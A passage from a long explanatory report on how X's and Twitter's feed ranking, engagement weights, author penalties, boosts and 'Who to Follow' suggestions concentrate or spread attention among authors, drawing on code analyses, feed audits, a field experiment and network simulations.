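Two of X's rules can help less-known authors. The weight for a new follow benefits only authors whom the viewer doesn't follow yet. If the model expected a 0.5% chance that the viewer would follow the unknown comedian, this would add 0.02 to the score. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that the other rule, which dates from July, favours people who follow each other. It raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between them. If the viewer and the unknown comedian followed each other, the 0.4% chance of a reply would be worth 0.08 instead of 0.02, and the discount for strangers would disappear. The unknown comedian's score would then be 0.117, almost equal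 to the well-known comedian's.

This second rule probably spreads attention a little, since celebrities follow back very few of their fans. But it depends on the model predicting a reply, so it does little for friends whose posts the viewer enjoys without replying.

### Several posts by the same author

After adding up the points, X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. The best post keeps its full score. With the settings published in August, the multiplier for an author's nth post is

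0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(n − 1)

The multiplier is 62.5% for the second post, 43.75% for the third and about 34% for the fourth, and it never drops below 25%.

If the well-known comedian had four posts that each scored 0.118, the rule would leave them at 0.118, 0.074, 0.052 and 0.041. The unknown comedian's 0.043 would be higher than only the last. The rule would have more effect if the two comedians' original scores were closer. Foreground Digital also points out that the rule compares only posts that X is ranking at the same time, so an author can avoid most of the penalty by leaving gaps between posts.

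Because the rule applies within each viewer's feed, it penalizes a local club that posts four times in an afternoon to a few hundred readers, but not an author whose single post ranks first in ten million feeds.

### Where popularity enters the system

Twitter's 2023 ranking code used popularity explicitly in several places. The software that searched for posts from accounts a user didn't follow had a setting for a post's retweet count, according to 21CTO's *Inside Twitter's Open-Source Recommendation Algorithm*. Another component, TweepCred, rated each account's influence with a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links they receive. The model that predicted users' reactions also used early engagement as an input.

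X's current system relies more on each viewer's own history, which makes the influence of popularity harder to see.

| Part of the system | Twitter in 2023 | X in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding posts by followed accounts | Indirect, through the number of followers | Indirect, through the number of followers |
| Finding posts by strangers | Direct, through retweet counts | Indirect, through past reactions; possibly direct, through like thresholds |
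| Predicting reactions | Direct, through early engagement | Indirect, through the viewer's history with the author; direct use of counts unconfirmed |
| Weighting the predictions | None | None |
| Lowering repeated posts by one author | None | None |

The unconfirmed entry matters most because, if it is right, X has the kind of feedback that made early luck so important in the popularity lists. X's code has attached engagement counts to candidate posts since May, and codepointer states that the model uses them. In codepointer's example, one person sees a post after an hour, when it has 100 likes, and another sees it after three hours, when it has 500. The model may make different predictions for the two people because of the count alone.

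Mick reports a more direct effect, in which a post can reach strangers by one more route after its first like and by another after its 32nd. An account with a million followers would pass both thresholds within minutes, whereas an account with 100 followers would need nearly a third of them to like the post to reach the second. The thresholds give no further advantage above 32 likes, so they hold back the smallest accounts but don't favor the largest over others that reach 32.

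Some of the filters are also more lenient toward large accounts. According to Mick, X's automatic labels for spam replies already skipped large accounts before X extended part of this protection to everyone else. X also applies 26 fewer checks to a post when the viewer follows its author, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. It can therefore show followers a post that it hides from strangers. This is sensible because followers have asked for the account's posts, but it means that a spam filter's mistake hides a little-known author's post from a larger share of their potential audience.

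One rule uses follower counts in the opposite direction, by giving posts from small accounts some extra exposure.

### Whether X eliminated hand-made rules

X wrote in its notes on the January release that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input defined by a programmer, such as the number of likes in the last hour. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as showing fewer posts by strangers. If the claim were true without exceptions, any advantage for popular accounts would have to come from patterns the model had learned.

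The second half of the claim was always qualified. Even the January code had rules for repeated authors and for posts by strangers. The August code makes five adjustments after the weighted sum. It applies those two rules, lifts small accounts, pushes posts with a negative total to the bottom, and replaces some similar posts with more varied ones. The bonus for people who follow each other is another explicit rule, and Hutchinson remarks that X should not have needed it. A model that already predicted whom people wanted to hear from would have put their friends near the top by itself.

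People or a simple tuning procedure also seem to be choosing the weights. According to Mick's record, the penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 47.52 in late September and 52.272 in mid-October. Each increase was exactly 10%, which looks more like a manual adjustment than a value learned from data. Later changes were smaller and did not follow this pattern.

The first half of the claim is harder to judge. The engagement counts and the mutual-follow score in the May code are hand-defined. If they are inputs to the model, X has brought hand-made features back, but if the software uses them only in filters and in the rules applied afterwards, the claim about features may still hold. The distinction matters less for concentration than it seems to, because a model that isn't given follower counts can still learn to favour well-known authors from patterns in its training data.

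### Boosts for chosen accounts

Engagement-based ranking applies the same formula to everyone, even if popular authors do better under it. A platform can also decide to favour particular accounts. This can concentrate attention further, but that increase isn't caused by engagement predictions.

Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from subscribers to Twitter Blue, its paid service, by four for people who followed them and by two for people who did not. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay stresses, this boosted the score, not the number of views, so the effect on reach could have been less than twofold or more than fourfold.

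If a post needs a score of 0.05 to appear in the part of the feed that a viewer reads, doubling its score from 0.02 to 0.04 has no effect, but doubling it from 0.03 to 0.06 gains the post a view. A post that already scored 0.12 would have appeared anyway, so doubling its score only moves it up the page. The boost therefore helped most when a post was just below the cut-off, and only Twitter could know how often that happened.

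Many subscribers were not famous, so the boost may have moved attention from popular accounts to paying ones without making it more concentrated. Foreground Digital's list of multipliers in the August 2026 code has none for subscribers, though a rule elsewhere in X's systems could still favour them.

In the best-known case, the newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that Twitter engineers had boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Biden. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also mentions criticism that Musk had increased his own reach. The code that Twitter released in March 2023 had a label for Musk's posts, which a company engineer said was there only to collect statistics. The newsletter helloai found neither that label nor any multiplier for classes of creators in the code X had published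 in 2026 before the August release. But published code might not show a boost like the one Platformer described, because engineers could apply it through a private setting and remove it later.

In the 2024 paper *Revealing The Secret Power*, Alessandro Galeazzi and colleagues looked for boosts using public view counts for more than 40 million posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US presidential election. Posts with links to other websites had up to eight times less visibility. Visibility also varied by account, for example between Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's.

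Such differences are a reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence of a deliberate boost. If two politicians each have ten million followers and one provokes twice as many replies, engagement-based ranking will show that politician's posts to more people even if nobody intended it. A sudden jump in one account's views would be more suspicious, especially if views of comparable accounts stayed flat and nothing in the news explained the jump.

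A boost can also keep affecting an account's reach after an engineer deletes it from the code, because the account has gained followers and the model has learned from the extra reactions. Anyone who examined the code at that point would find an ordinary prediction and no sign of the boost.

### What the code leaves out

The released code omits most of what determines how X ranks posts. X described the January version as representative of the model it used internally, apart from some changes needed to run it at full scale. But the model's behaviour depends on what it learned from billions of reactions, and two models with identical code could treat unknown authors very differently if X trained them on different data. Gregor Wiedemann and other experts quoted by Leibniz-HBI considered the publication of limited value for this reason.

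The public code also omits some settings. In December Mick found that X had begun checking whether posts were fishing for replies, and that X described such posts as getting no points for predicted replies. The public code did not include the final switch that would put this into effect. Mick thinks it is on, but outsiders cannot confirm that. The August code also includes a way to withhold certain posts from certain viewers as an experiment. Its default is zero, but that does not show whether X is running such an experiment.

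Even a complete and accurate copy of the code would not be enough to calculate the share of views that goes to the top 1% of authors. In the example above, one comedian's post scored about twice as high as the other's before the discount. Both posts could appear near the top of the feed, or only one could appear, depending on what else is available to the viewer at that moment. Calculating the effect on millions of authors would require the live posts, the follower network and the viewers' histories. X has all of these and could calculate how concentration changes when it alters a weight. Outsiders have had to compare what people see in their feeds with and without ranking.

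## Ranked and chronological timelines compared on Twitter and X

For years, Twitter and then X have let users switch between a ranked timeline and a chronological one. Researchers can therefore collect both timelines for the same person at almost the same moment and count which authors gain or lose places. The person's tastes, the accounts they follow and the day's news are the same for both, so none of these alone can explain a difference. The difference still combines two effects, because the ranked timeline reorders posts from accounts the person follows and also adds posts from accounts they don't.

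The main comparisons date from 2020 to 2024, before X introduced its current ranking system in January 2026.

### Variety for one viewer, concentration across viewers

A ranked feed can show each person more authors and still give a few authors a larger share of all views. Suppose four people each see four posts. Authors A to H are ordinary accounts, and P, Q and R are celebrities.

| Viewer | Authors in the chronological feed | Authors in the ranked feed |
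|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A, B | P, Q, R, A |
| 2 | C, C, C, D | P, Q, R, C |
| 3 | E, E, E, F | P, Q, R, E |
| 4 | G, G, G, H | P, Q, R, G |

Each viewer sees two authors in the chronological feed and four in the ranked one. The Gini coefficient for the authors in any one viewer's feed falls from 0.25 to 0 under ranking, because each author has exactly one post in the ranked feed. But across all viewers, the three most viewed authors' total rises from 9 of the 16 views to 12, and the Gini coefficient for all 11 authors rises from 0.45 to 0.57.

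Measuring concentration requires feeds from many more viewers than the few needed to measure variety, because an author with ten million readers and an author with ten may each appear once in a single feed.

### Eight test accounts in 2020

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, used eight test accounts to measure variety in the ranked and chronological feeds. They took a random sample of 10,000 people who followed members of the US Congress and grouped those with public profiles by whom they followed into eight communities, four on the left and four on the right. For each community, they created a test account that followed almost all the same people as its most typical member. From 10 April to 11 May 2020, their software recorded the first 50 posts in each feed twice a day.

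Over the month, the average test account saw 1,169 authors in its ranked feed and 663 in its chronological feed. The ten most common authors accounted for 24% of the ranked posts and 52% of the chronological ones. (The paper's introduction gives 21% and 45%, a similar gap.) The average Gini coefficient was 0.59 for the ranked feeds and 0.72 for the chronological ones. It was lower in the ranked feed for all eight accounts.

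The ranked feeds showed a wider mix of accounts than the chronological ones, probably because accounts that post often fill more of a chronological feed. CNN supplied 10% of one test account's chronological posts but only 3% of its ranked posts. The ranked feeds also drew 55% of their posts from accounts that the test accounts didn't follow, which added variety.

Other researchers have found the opposite when they looked only at followed accounts. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) cites an audit in which Twitter's ranking made exposure to these accounts more unequal, and the crowdsourced audit described earlier suggests the same. The findings can all be true because inequality depends on which accounts are counted. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, and the ranked feed shows one post each from 20 of them and from 30 accounts they don't follow. The Gini coefficient is 0 among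 the 50 authors in the feed but 0.8 among the 100 followed accounts, because 80 of those got no views.

Eight viewers are too few to measure concentration across the platform. Bandy and Diakopoulos did identify authors who were influential in communities on both sides of politics, or who appeared in the feeds of both left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts. These authors supplied 31% of the chronological posts but only 18% of the ranked ones. In this small sample, ranking seems to have reduced the share of posts from authors who reach both sides, although an author can dominate one side's feeds without reaching the other.

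The test accounts never liked, clicked or replied to anything, so Twitter could personalise their feeds using little more than the list of accounts they followed. A real user's feed also reflects years of likes, clicks and replies, so it may favour authors the user already likes.

### Real users' feeds in February 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) uses ranked and chronological feeds collected from 806 US Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023, less than four months after Elon Musk bought the company. A browser extension recorded each person's ranked feed while the researchers requested the chronological version from Twitter. The table describes the first ten posts in each feed.

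| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Author's followers, median | 139,874 | 92,959 |
| Author's followers, mean | 3.9 million | 4.9 million |
| Author's followers, 95th percentile | 25.7 million | 18.8 million |
| Likes on the post, median | 39 | 744 |
| Age of the post, median | 1.5 hours | 15 hours |
| Posts whose author the viewer follows | 69% | 57% |

The ranked feed favoured popular posts much more clearly than popular accounts. Its typical post had about 19 times as many likes as the typical post in the chronological feed, but came from an account with a third fewer followers. The ranked posts had more likes partly because they were older and had had more time to collect them.

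The mean number of followers rose even though the median and the 95th percentile both fell, so the increase almost certainly comes from a few very large accounts, chiefly Musk's. His posts appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, where President Biden's official account came second with 295.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to count how many different people each account reached, which comes closer to measuring concentration across viewers. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one, for a total of 376 viewers.

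| Account | Viewers reached in chronological feeds | Viewers reached in ranked feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 | 179 |
| President Biden (official account) | 74 | 68 |
| Jack Posobiec, right-wing activist | 31 | 63 |
| Hodgetwins, conservative commentators | 11 | 50 |
| The New York Times | 56 | 23 |
| Associated Press | 52 | 12 |
| The Onion, satirical newspaper | 46 | 3 |

Musk and Biden were the only two accounts in the top ten for both feeds. The other accounts in both lists were also well known, but most of those in the chronological top ten were news organisations, while commentators and entertainment accounts took most of the places in the ranked one.

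Efstratiou and colleagues also calculated centralization, which is high when one account reaches far more viewers than all the others. Centralization was 0.24 for the chronological feeds and 0.46 for the ranked ones. These numbers nearly match the shares of viewers Musk reached, 25% and 48%, because the average account reached fewer than two people. The researchers agree that Musk was probably the main cause of the increase, so the increase is poor evidence about popular accounts in general.

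Musk's gain may not be a result of engagement-based ranking, because the deliberate boost to his account that Platformer reported dates from the same month. Musk denied the boost, but Milli and colleagues write that their data seem to show an abnormally large one compared with other accounts.

The evidence for extra concentration is weaker without Musk. The next nine accounts in the chronological feeds reached 421 viewers, and the next nine in the ranked feeds reached 431, counting a person once for each account that reached them. But the ranked feeds contained fewer posts and only about 17,700 viewer-account pairs, compared with 31,900 in the chronological feeds. The next nine accounts therefore made up 2.4% of pairs in the ranked feeds, up from 1.3% in the chronological feeds.

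Shorter feeds alone could produce some of this rise. If a feed is cut in half, an account that appeared once has an even chance of disappearing, but one that appeared three times will often remain. Shorter feeds cannot explain Musk's increase, because he reached more people even though the feeds were shorter.

### What role follower count played

Efstratiou and colleagues examined which accounts gained viewers by comparing 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. An account's number of followers made no detectable difference (p = 0.14) after they controlled for its politics, verification, posting style and contact with Musk.

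Accounts that stirred up conflict gained viewers, and official business and government accounts lost them. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying Twitter had the largest advantage. They gained about 1.5 more viewers out of 376 than similar accounts did, or four in every thousand. Musk's attention may have brought them an audience, or he may have replied to people who were already becoming popular.

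Large accounts may still have had an advantage despite the result for followers, because Efstratiou and colleagues measured how an account's reach changed between the two feeds, not the reach itself. If one account reached 60 viewers in both feeds and another reached 3 in both, neither gained from ranking, but the first still had 20 times the audience.

Their comparison also leaves out most small accounts. Three followers among 376 people correspond to about 0.8% of users, a level that few accounts reach. The researchers also capped the largest 1% of gains and of losses to keep extreme cases from dominating the results. Their result is therefore evidence that ranking did not favour the biggest established accounts over other established accounts, but it does not show how someone with 50 followers would have fared.

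Both feeds came from the same people, but Efstratiou and colleagues caution that the algorithm alone may not explain the differences between them. If a viewer saw more of Posobiec, the algorithm may have been promoting him to everyone, or it may have correctly predicted what that viewer would click on.

### Posts by strangers during the 2024 election

About half of the posts in X's main feed in late 2024 came from accounts the viewer did not follow. A chronological feed does not recommend such posts, so it cannot serve as a baseline for them. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) instead compared the ranked feeds of 120 test accounts with one another. They recorded the feeds four times a day from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the US presidential election, and collected 9.79 million posts.

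Thirty of the accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, and 30 followed a balanced selection. The other 30 followed nobody, like new users, and so saw only posts by strangers. Like the test accounts of 2020, none of the accounts reacted to any posts.

Ye and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for the strangers in each test account's feed, and the average was above 0.45. The right-leaning accounts had the most unequal feeds. The new accounts had the most diverse feeds, perhaps because X had too little data on them to favor a few authors.

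Ye and colleagues gave more weight to posts near the top of a feed, so their Gini coefficients are not comparable with those from 2020. They assumed that the top 20% of posts receive 70% of a viewer's attention. In a feed of 500 posts, the hundredth counts about 30% as much as the first. These weights create inequality even if all authors appear equally often. If 500 authors had one post each in such a feed, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.67. The effect shrinks over many visits as authors appear in different positions, but the published coefficients still reflect both the assumed attention and how often each author appeared.

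The greater variety in new accounts' feeds also doesn't mean that new users spread attention more widely. If X showed every new user the same 1,000 authors equally often, each feed would have a Gini coefficient of 0, but all of the new users' attention would go to 1,000 authors out of millions. To detect this, researchers would have to combine all the new accounts' feeds and measure their overlap.

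Following a few political accounts changed which accounts outside a user's follow list gained exposure. Compared with the balanced accounts, the left-leaning ones saw more of Ron Filipkowski, a former prosecutor who criticises conservatives, and less of Musk. The right-leaning ones saw more of the right-wing influencer catturd2. Some leading accounts on each side got over 50% more exposure in that side's feeds than in balanced ones. This personalisation makes it harder for one account to dominate the whole platform, but the accounts that benefit on each side may still be those already popular there.

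### Follows that outlast the ranked feed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment long enough to show whether the ranked feed changes whom people follow, which comparing two feeds at one moment cannot show. In the summer of 2023, they paid active X users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 participants at the end, about three quarters had used the ranked feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so some people in each group had to switch.

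Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked feed affected whom they followed. At the end, 11.7% of those who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched were also more likely to follow conservative political activists. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological feed had no detectable effect; about 10% followed a conservative account whether they switched or not.

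The increase is statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. Gauthier and colleagues could check the follows of only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed, so the gap of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 7 points.

The one-way result makes sense if the ranked feed shows people accounts that they then follow, and keep following after the ranking is switched off. Consistent with this, the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. This comparison uses an even smaller group, who had installed a browser extension to record their feeds.

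Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed are more easily influenced by a ranked one, or differ in some other way that affects whom they follow. Those who chose it were slightly older and better educated than the other participants, and used X more often. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry in political attitudes, but Gauthier and colleagues say they cannot rule out differences they did not measure, such as a desire for control.

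If follows persist, a temporary boost can have lasting effects. Suppose X shows an activist's posts to 100,000 strangers for one month and 2% of them follow her. After the boost ends, those 2,000 people can still see her posts as in-network posts. If each sees ten a month, she still gets 20,000 views a month because of the boost, and some of the likes and reposts from those views may bring her more followers. Lum and Lazovich's simulated accounts kept an early advantage in the same way, and the experiment suggests this can happen with real users.

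The advantage may not be permanent. In Zhu and Lerman's data from 2014, users unfollowed almost as many accounts as they added, although accounts with large followings lost followers less often. Seven weeks is too short to show how many of the new follows would last for years.

Gauthier and colleagues were studying politics and sorted accounts by political leaning and type, not by size, so the new follows could have gone to a few famous activists or to many obscure ones. As in February, posts in the ranked feed were more popular, with a median of 933 likes compared with 40 in the chronological feed. News outlets supplied 11% of the ranked posts and 27% of the chronological ones. The ranked feed therefore again took attention away from a group that includes some of the platform's largest accounts.

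### If everyone switched at once

In all these studies, most other people on the platform continued to use the ranked feed. This was true even of Twitter's own experiment, which included tens of millions of accounts. According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), the company included 5% of all accounts and gave a chronological feed to a fifth of these, or 1% of the total.

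Ranking can affect what people see in a chronological feed, because the people they follow may retweet posts from a ranked one. Twitter's chronological feed includes retweets, so 31% of the chronological posts that Milli and colleagues collected were written by people the viewer did not follow.

Comparing one person's ranked and chronological feeds can understate how much ranking helps a celebrity, because ranking also affects which posts are retweeted into the chronological feed. Suppose you use a chronological feed and follow 50 people who all use the ranked one. If the ranked feed shows a celebrity's post to 40 of them and 5% of those retweet it, you can expect two retweets of it in your feed. If everyone used a chronological feed and only four of the 50 saw the post, you could expect 0.2 retweets, so you would probably never see it.

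The accounts that people follow create a similar problem. Lum and Lazovich pointed out that Twitter's earlier recommendations had influenced which accounts people followed, and changing a setting does not undo that. Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks without ranking had no detectable effect on the kinds of accounts their participants followed.

Other effects of a general switch to chronological feeds could make attention more concentrated. If every reader switched, accounts would have a strong reason to post more often. A news organisation with a large staff can post every few minutes, which most individuals cannot do. In the test accounts' feeds from 2020, prolific accounts already took up far more space in the chronological version than in the ranked one, even though constant posting brought little reward from most readers at the time.

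The total effect of ranking on concentration could therefore be larger or smaller than the difference between one person's two feeds. Simulations can switch every user to a chronological feed at once, but they have to assume how people would respond. X could test this with real users by switching whole groups who mostly follow one another, such as everyone in one country, and comparing them with similar groups that kept the ranked feed. Retweets and posting habits would have time to adjust, although users would start with follower lists built up during the years of ranking.

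## Twitter's account suggestions and the growth of follower networks

Platforms also influence whom people follow by suggesting accounts. Like follows gained through a ranked feed, the resulting follows can increase an account's reach long afterwards. If suggestions favour accounts that already have many followers, they further concentrate attention in a way that later looks like the result of users' own choices.

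### Suggesting friends of friends

Social networks commonly suggest "friends of friends", the accounts followed by people you follow. Suppose you follow Ana, Ben and Cara, who all follow the same newspaper. Ana also follows a potter, Ben a cyclist and Cara a poet. You don't follow any of these four accounts, so they are the software's candidates. The newspaper's chance of being suggested depends on how the software chooses among them.

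| Way of choosing one suggestion | Newspaper | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Show the account that most of your friends follow | 100% | 0% |
| Pick a friend at random, then an account that friend follows | 50% | 17% |
| Pick any of the four candidates at random | 25% | 25% |

*WTF*, a 2013 paper by Gupta, Goel and other Twitter engineers, describes how the company's "Who to Follow" feature worked. For each user, the software took random steps through the follower network to find about 500 nearby accounts, which the engineers called the user's "circle of trust". It then scored the accounts that those 500 followed. The standard version combined about 20 methods, including this one, so no single row of the table matches what Twitter showed users.

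The middle row is the easiest to analyse. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, proved that if links are otherwise random, the chance that a suggestion names a particular account is almost exactly

the account's followers / all follows on the platform

If suggestions were proportional to follower counts, then on a platform with a million follows, an account with 10,000 followers would get 1% of all suggestions, and an account with 100 followers would get 0.01%. Both would get the same number of suggestions per follower, so if users accepted all suggestions equally often, both accounts would grow by the same percentage. This is the proportional feedback of Pólya's urn, which preserves a lead without increasing the leader's expected share.

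### What happened when Twitter introduced suggestions

Twitter launched "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010 and rolled it out to all users within about a week. Su and colleagues, one of whom worked at Twitter, compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout. The average number of new follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day, which they calculated as a 22% increase.

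They then grouped accounts by how many followers they had 30 days before the launch. Accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers, including those with fewer than ten, gained new followers roughly 15% faster than before. Accounts with at least 100,000 gained them about 50% faster. The share of new follows that went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers rose from 25% to 29%.

Twitter does not seem to have suggested the largest accounts more often per follower than smaller ones. The suggestion logs from 2010 no longer existed, so Su and colleagues used a week of logs from October 2015. The number of suggestions per follower differed by at most a factor of two between small and large accounts, and it was lowest for the largest accounts. Su and colleagues think Twitter had deliberately limited suggestions of popular accounts to add variety.

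The gains differed mainly because large accounts had been growing slowly. Before the launch, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3% a day and accounts with over a million by about 0.1%. If suggestions added 0.05 percentage points a day to both growth rates, the smaller accounts' rate would rise by a sixth and the larger accounts' by half. Su and colleagues found similar increases.

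Large accounts may have grown slowly because they were running out of new people to reach. The followers of a typical account with 1,000 followers were themselves followed by about a million different people, or 1,000 per follower. For an account with a million followers, that number was only about ten million, or ten per follower.

Users' preferences also helped popular accounts. In the 2015 data, people accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion. They may have recognised the names, or Twitter may have had better information about which users would be interested in those accounts. To the extent that people preferred famous accounts, this part of the gain came from their own choices, although Twitter's software had suggested the accounts.

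Su and colleagues call the overall result "rich get richer". This is true of the boost from suggestions, but the most popular accounts still had the lowest percentage growth after the launch. In the example, they would grow by 0.15% a day, compared with 0.35% for the smaller accounts. Their share of all followers was therefore probably still falling. On this evidence, suggestions slowed the trend towards more equal follower counts but did not reverse it.

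### Other explanations for the jump

The timing is the best evidence that suggestions caused the increase. Twitter released no other major product in those weeks, and the rise remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for user growth and the day of the week. But this check covered the total number of follows, not the difference between small and large accounts. If an unusually large number of new users joined in August and mostly followed celebrities, their follows would account for part of the large accounts' gain.

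Twitter gave the feature to everyone, so there was no comparison group without it. Some users would probably have found the same accounts later on their own. If so, the feature made those follows happen sooner, and its long-run effect was smaller than the jump. The data also leave out most follows that users had cancelled by August 2011. This removes passing interest, but it could distort the comparison if users unfollowed some kinds of account sooner than others.

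It is also unclear what Twitter would have looked like after several years without suggestions. Su and colleagues point out that users might have turned to public lists of recommended accounts. Such lists are the same for everyone, so they could have concentrated follows even more.

### Popular but varied suggestions on Tumblr

The blogging platform Tumblr provides a second test with real users. Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, examined follows made from January 2015 onwards. They counted a follow as the result of a suggestion if it came shortly after Tumblr displayed one. The typical blog people followed this way had about ten times as many followers as the typical blog they followed unprompted.

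The researchers also compared new users who had joined within 30 days of one another and whose first few follows were identical. Some made their next follow through a suggestion and others made it unprompted. In about 25,000 such comparisons, the users who took suggestions ended up following blogs that varied more from user to user.

Suggestions can favour popular blogs and still spread follows more widely. For example, if 40% of unprompted follows go to one blog with a million followers and the rest go to small blogs with 50 followers each, the median follow goes to a blog with 50 followers. If suggestions instead spread follows evenly over 1,000 blogs with 500 followers each, that median rises to 500, but the largest share going to any one blog falls from 40% to 0.1%. Tumblr also reshuffled its suggestions every time the page loaded, which probably helped spread follows.

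This comparison covers only new users' second to sixth follows, and people who take suggestions may differ from those who don't. It is still a reason not to assume that every suggestion system sends everyone to the same few accounts.

### Twenty rounds of suggestions in a simulation

Neither platform study followed the feedback for long, so researchers have simulated it. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, began with real data on 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, with links showing who had posted on whose wall. They divided users into a minority and a majority, then made several versions of the network by varying the minority's size and how often people linked within their own group.

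In each of 20 rounds, a randomly chosen fifth of the users received three friend-of-friend suggestions. They accepted one on average and were more likely to accept suggestions near the top of the list. The software then calculated new suggestions from the enlarged network.

The Gini coefficient for followers kept rising in both the minority and the majority. It rose fastest with SALSA, the scoring method behind Twitter's account suggestions, and with a method that looks for patterns in who follows whom. It rose much more slowly when the software picked friends of friends at random, or when it counted shared contacts but gave less weight to those with many connections.

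Suggestions became concentrated especially quickly in a network where the minority made up 10% of users and its members made about half of their links to one another, while the majority had no preference between the groups. After five rounds, the best-connected 1% of the minority (about 500 of 50,000 people) received more than 75% of the suggestions that went to their group. With the method based on weighted shared contacts, 75% went to about 20% of users. These figures are for suggestions, not views of posts.

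In this simulation, Fabbri and colleagues assumed that users followed only suggested accounts and never unfollowed anyone. Over 20 rounds, users added about two million links to a network that started with 2.8 million, all of them from suggestions. On Twitter in 2010, by contrast, the increase after the launch of suggestions amounted to about a fifth of new follows. The simulation also leaves out the slow natural growth of large accounts, which worked against concentration on Twitter. The result therefore shows which methods create the stronger feedback, but not how concentrated a real platform would become.

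### Effects that appear after suggestions stop

In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) simulated a network that also grew without suggestions. New users kept joining and linked first to strangers, then to those strangers' friends. For part of the simulation, everyone also received suggestions. One version suggested friends of friends at random, as in the last row of the table above, and users accepted half of the suggestions.

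These suggestions at first made the number of links per user more equal than it would have been without them, but later made it less equal. The Gini coefficient rose sharply once the suggestions stopped. Earlier users kept the extra links they had gained, while newcomers received no suggestions. As more newcomers joined, the well-connected users became a shrinking share of the network.

A short comparison can therefore miss the eventual effect or even get its direction wrong. The four weeks after Twitter launched account suggestions were too short to show such a delayed effect, and an ordinary experiment might not have shown it either. Zhang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which a random half of users received suggestions. It underestimated the inequality that would result if everyone received them, because the two halves were still linked to each other.

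### How the starting network affects minorities

Friend-of-friend suggestions depend on who already follows whom, so a group that few outsiders follow can be hard to discover. Suppose 20% of users belong to a minority. Only 5% of the accounts that majority users follow belong to the minority, while minority users divide their follows equally between the two groups. If everyone follows the same number of accounts, minority accounts receive 14% of all follows. Now suppose each suggestion is made by picking a random account that the user follows, then a random account that the first one follows. Only 11% of these suggestions are for minority accounts, because the first pick is usually a majority account, and majority accounts rarely follow the minority.

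Espín-Noboa and colleagues studied this in model networks of 2,000 users. They varied the size of the minority and each group's homophily, the tendency to follow people in one's own group. They then used an imitation of Twitter's feature to give every user ten suggestions, and counted how often each account appeared.

Minority accounts were under-represented among the most frequently suggested accounts when the majority mostly followed its own members, and over-represented when the majority mostly followed the minority. When neither group had a preference, minority accounts appeared roughly in proportion to their numbers. A group that was under-represented in the top 5% of the ranking was usually still under-represented in the top 80%.

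The starting network also affected inequality among individuals. For PageRank, the Gini coefficient was about 0.5 in networks where people favoured popular accounts, and 0.7 to 0.9 where group membership also affected their choices. The imitation of Twitter's feature showed a similar pattern but more inequality overall.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that minorities could become more visible by following one another more. In the example above, if minority members directed 80% of their follows to each other instead of 50%, their share of suggestions would rise from 11% to 20%, which matches their share of users. But about two thirds of the suggestions to follow them would go to other minority members, so their visibility among everyone else would grow less than their overall share of suggestions.

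A larger share of suggestions for a group may also do little for most of its members. In the simulation by Fabbri and colleagues, the close-knit minority received more than its share of suggestions, but more than three quarters of them went to 1% of its members.

### Popularity ranking among followed accounts

Once a creator has more followers, the design of the feed determines how much extra reach they bring. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated 1,000 users for 60 days under seven kinds of feed. Each feed showed ten posts from the previous 72 hours. Users chose which of them to react to at random, so no creator could do well by posting better material. (The simulation platform can use a language model to make users' decisions, but the researchers turned this off.)

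The researchers ran each feed on two kinds of network. In one, a few users had far more connections than everyone else, as on real platforms. In the other, links were random and users had similar numbers of connections. The feeds based on follows took 60% of their posts from followed accounts and 40% from the whole platform. The table gives the Gini coefficient for creators' impressions.

| Feed | Network with a few very popular users | Network with random links |
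|---|---|---|
| Whole platform, newest first | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Whole platform, most reactions first | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mainly followed accounts, newest first | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Mainly followed accounts, most reactions first | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Several signals combined | 0.42 | 0.26 |

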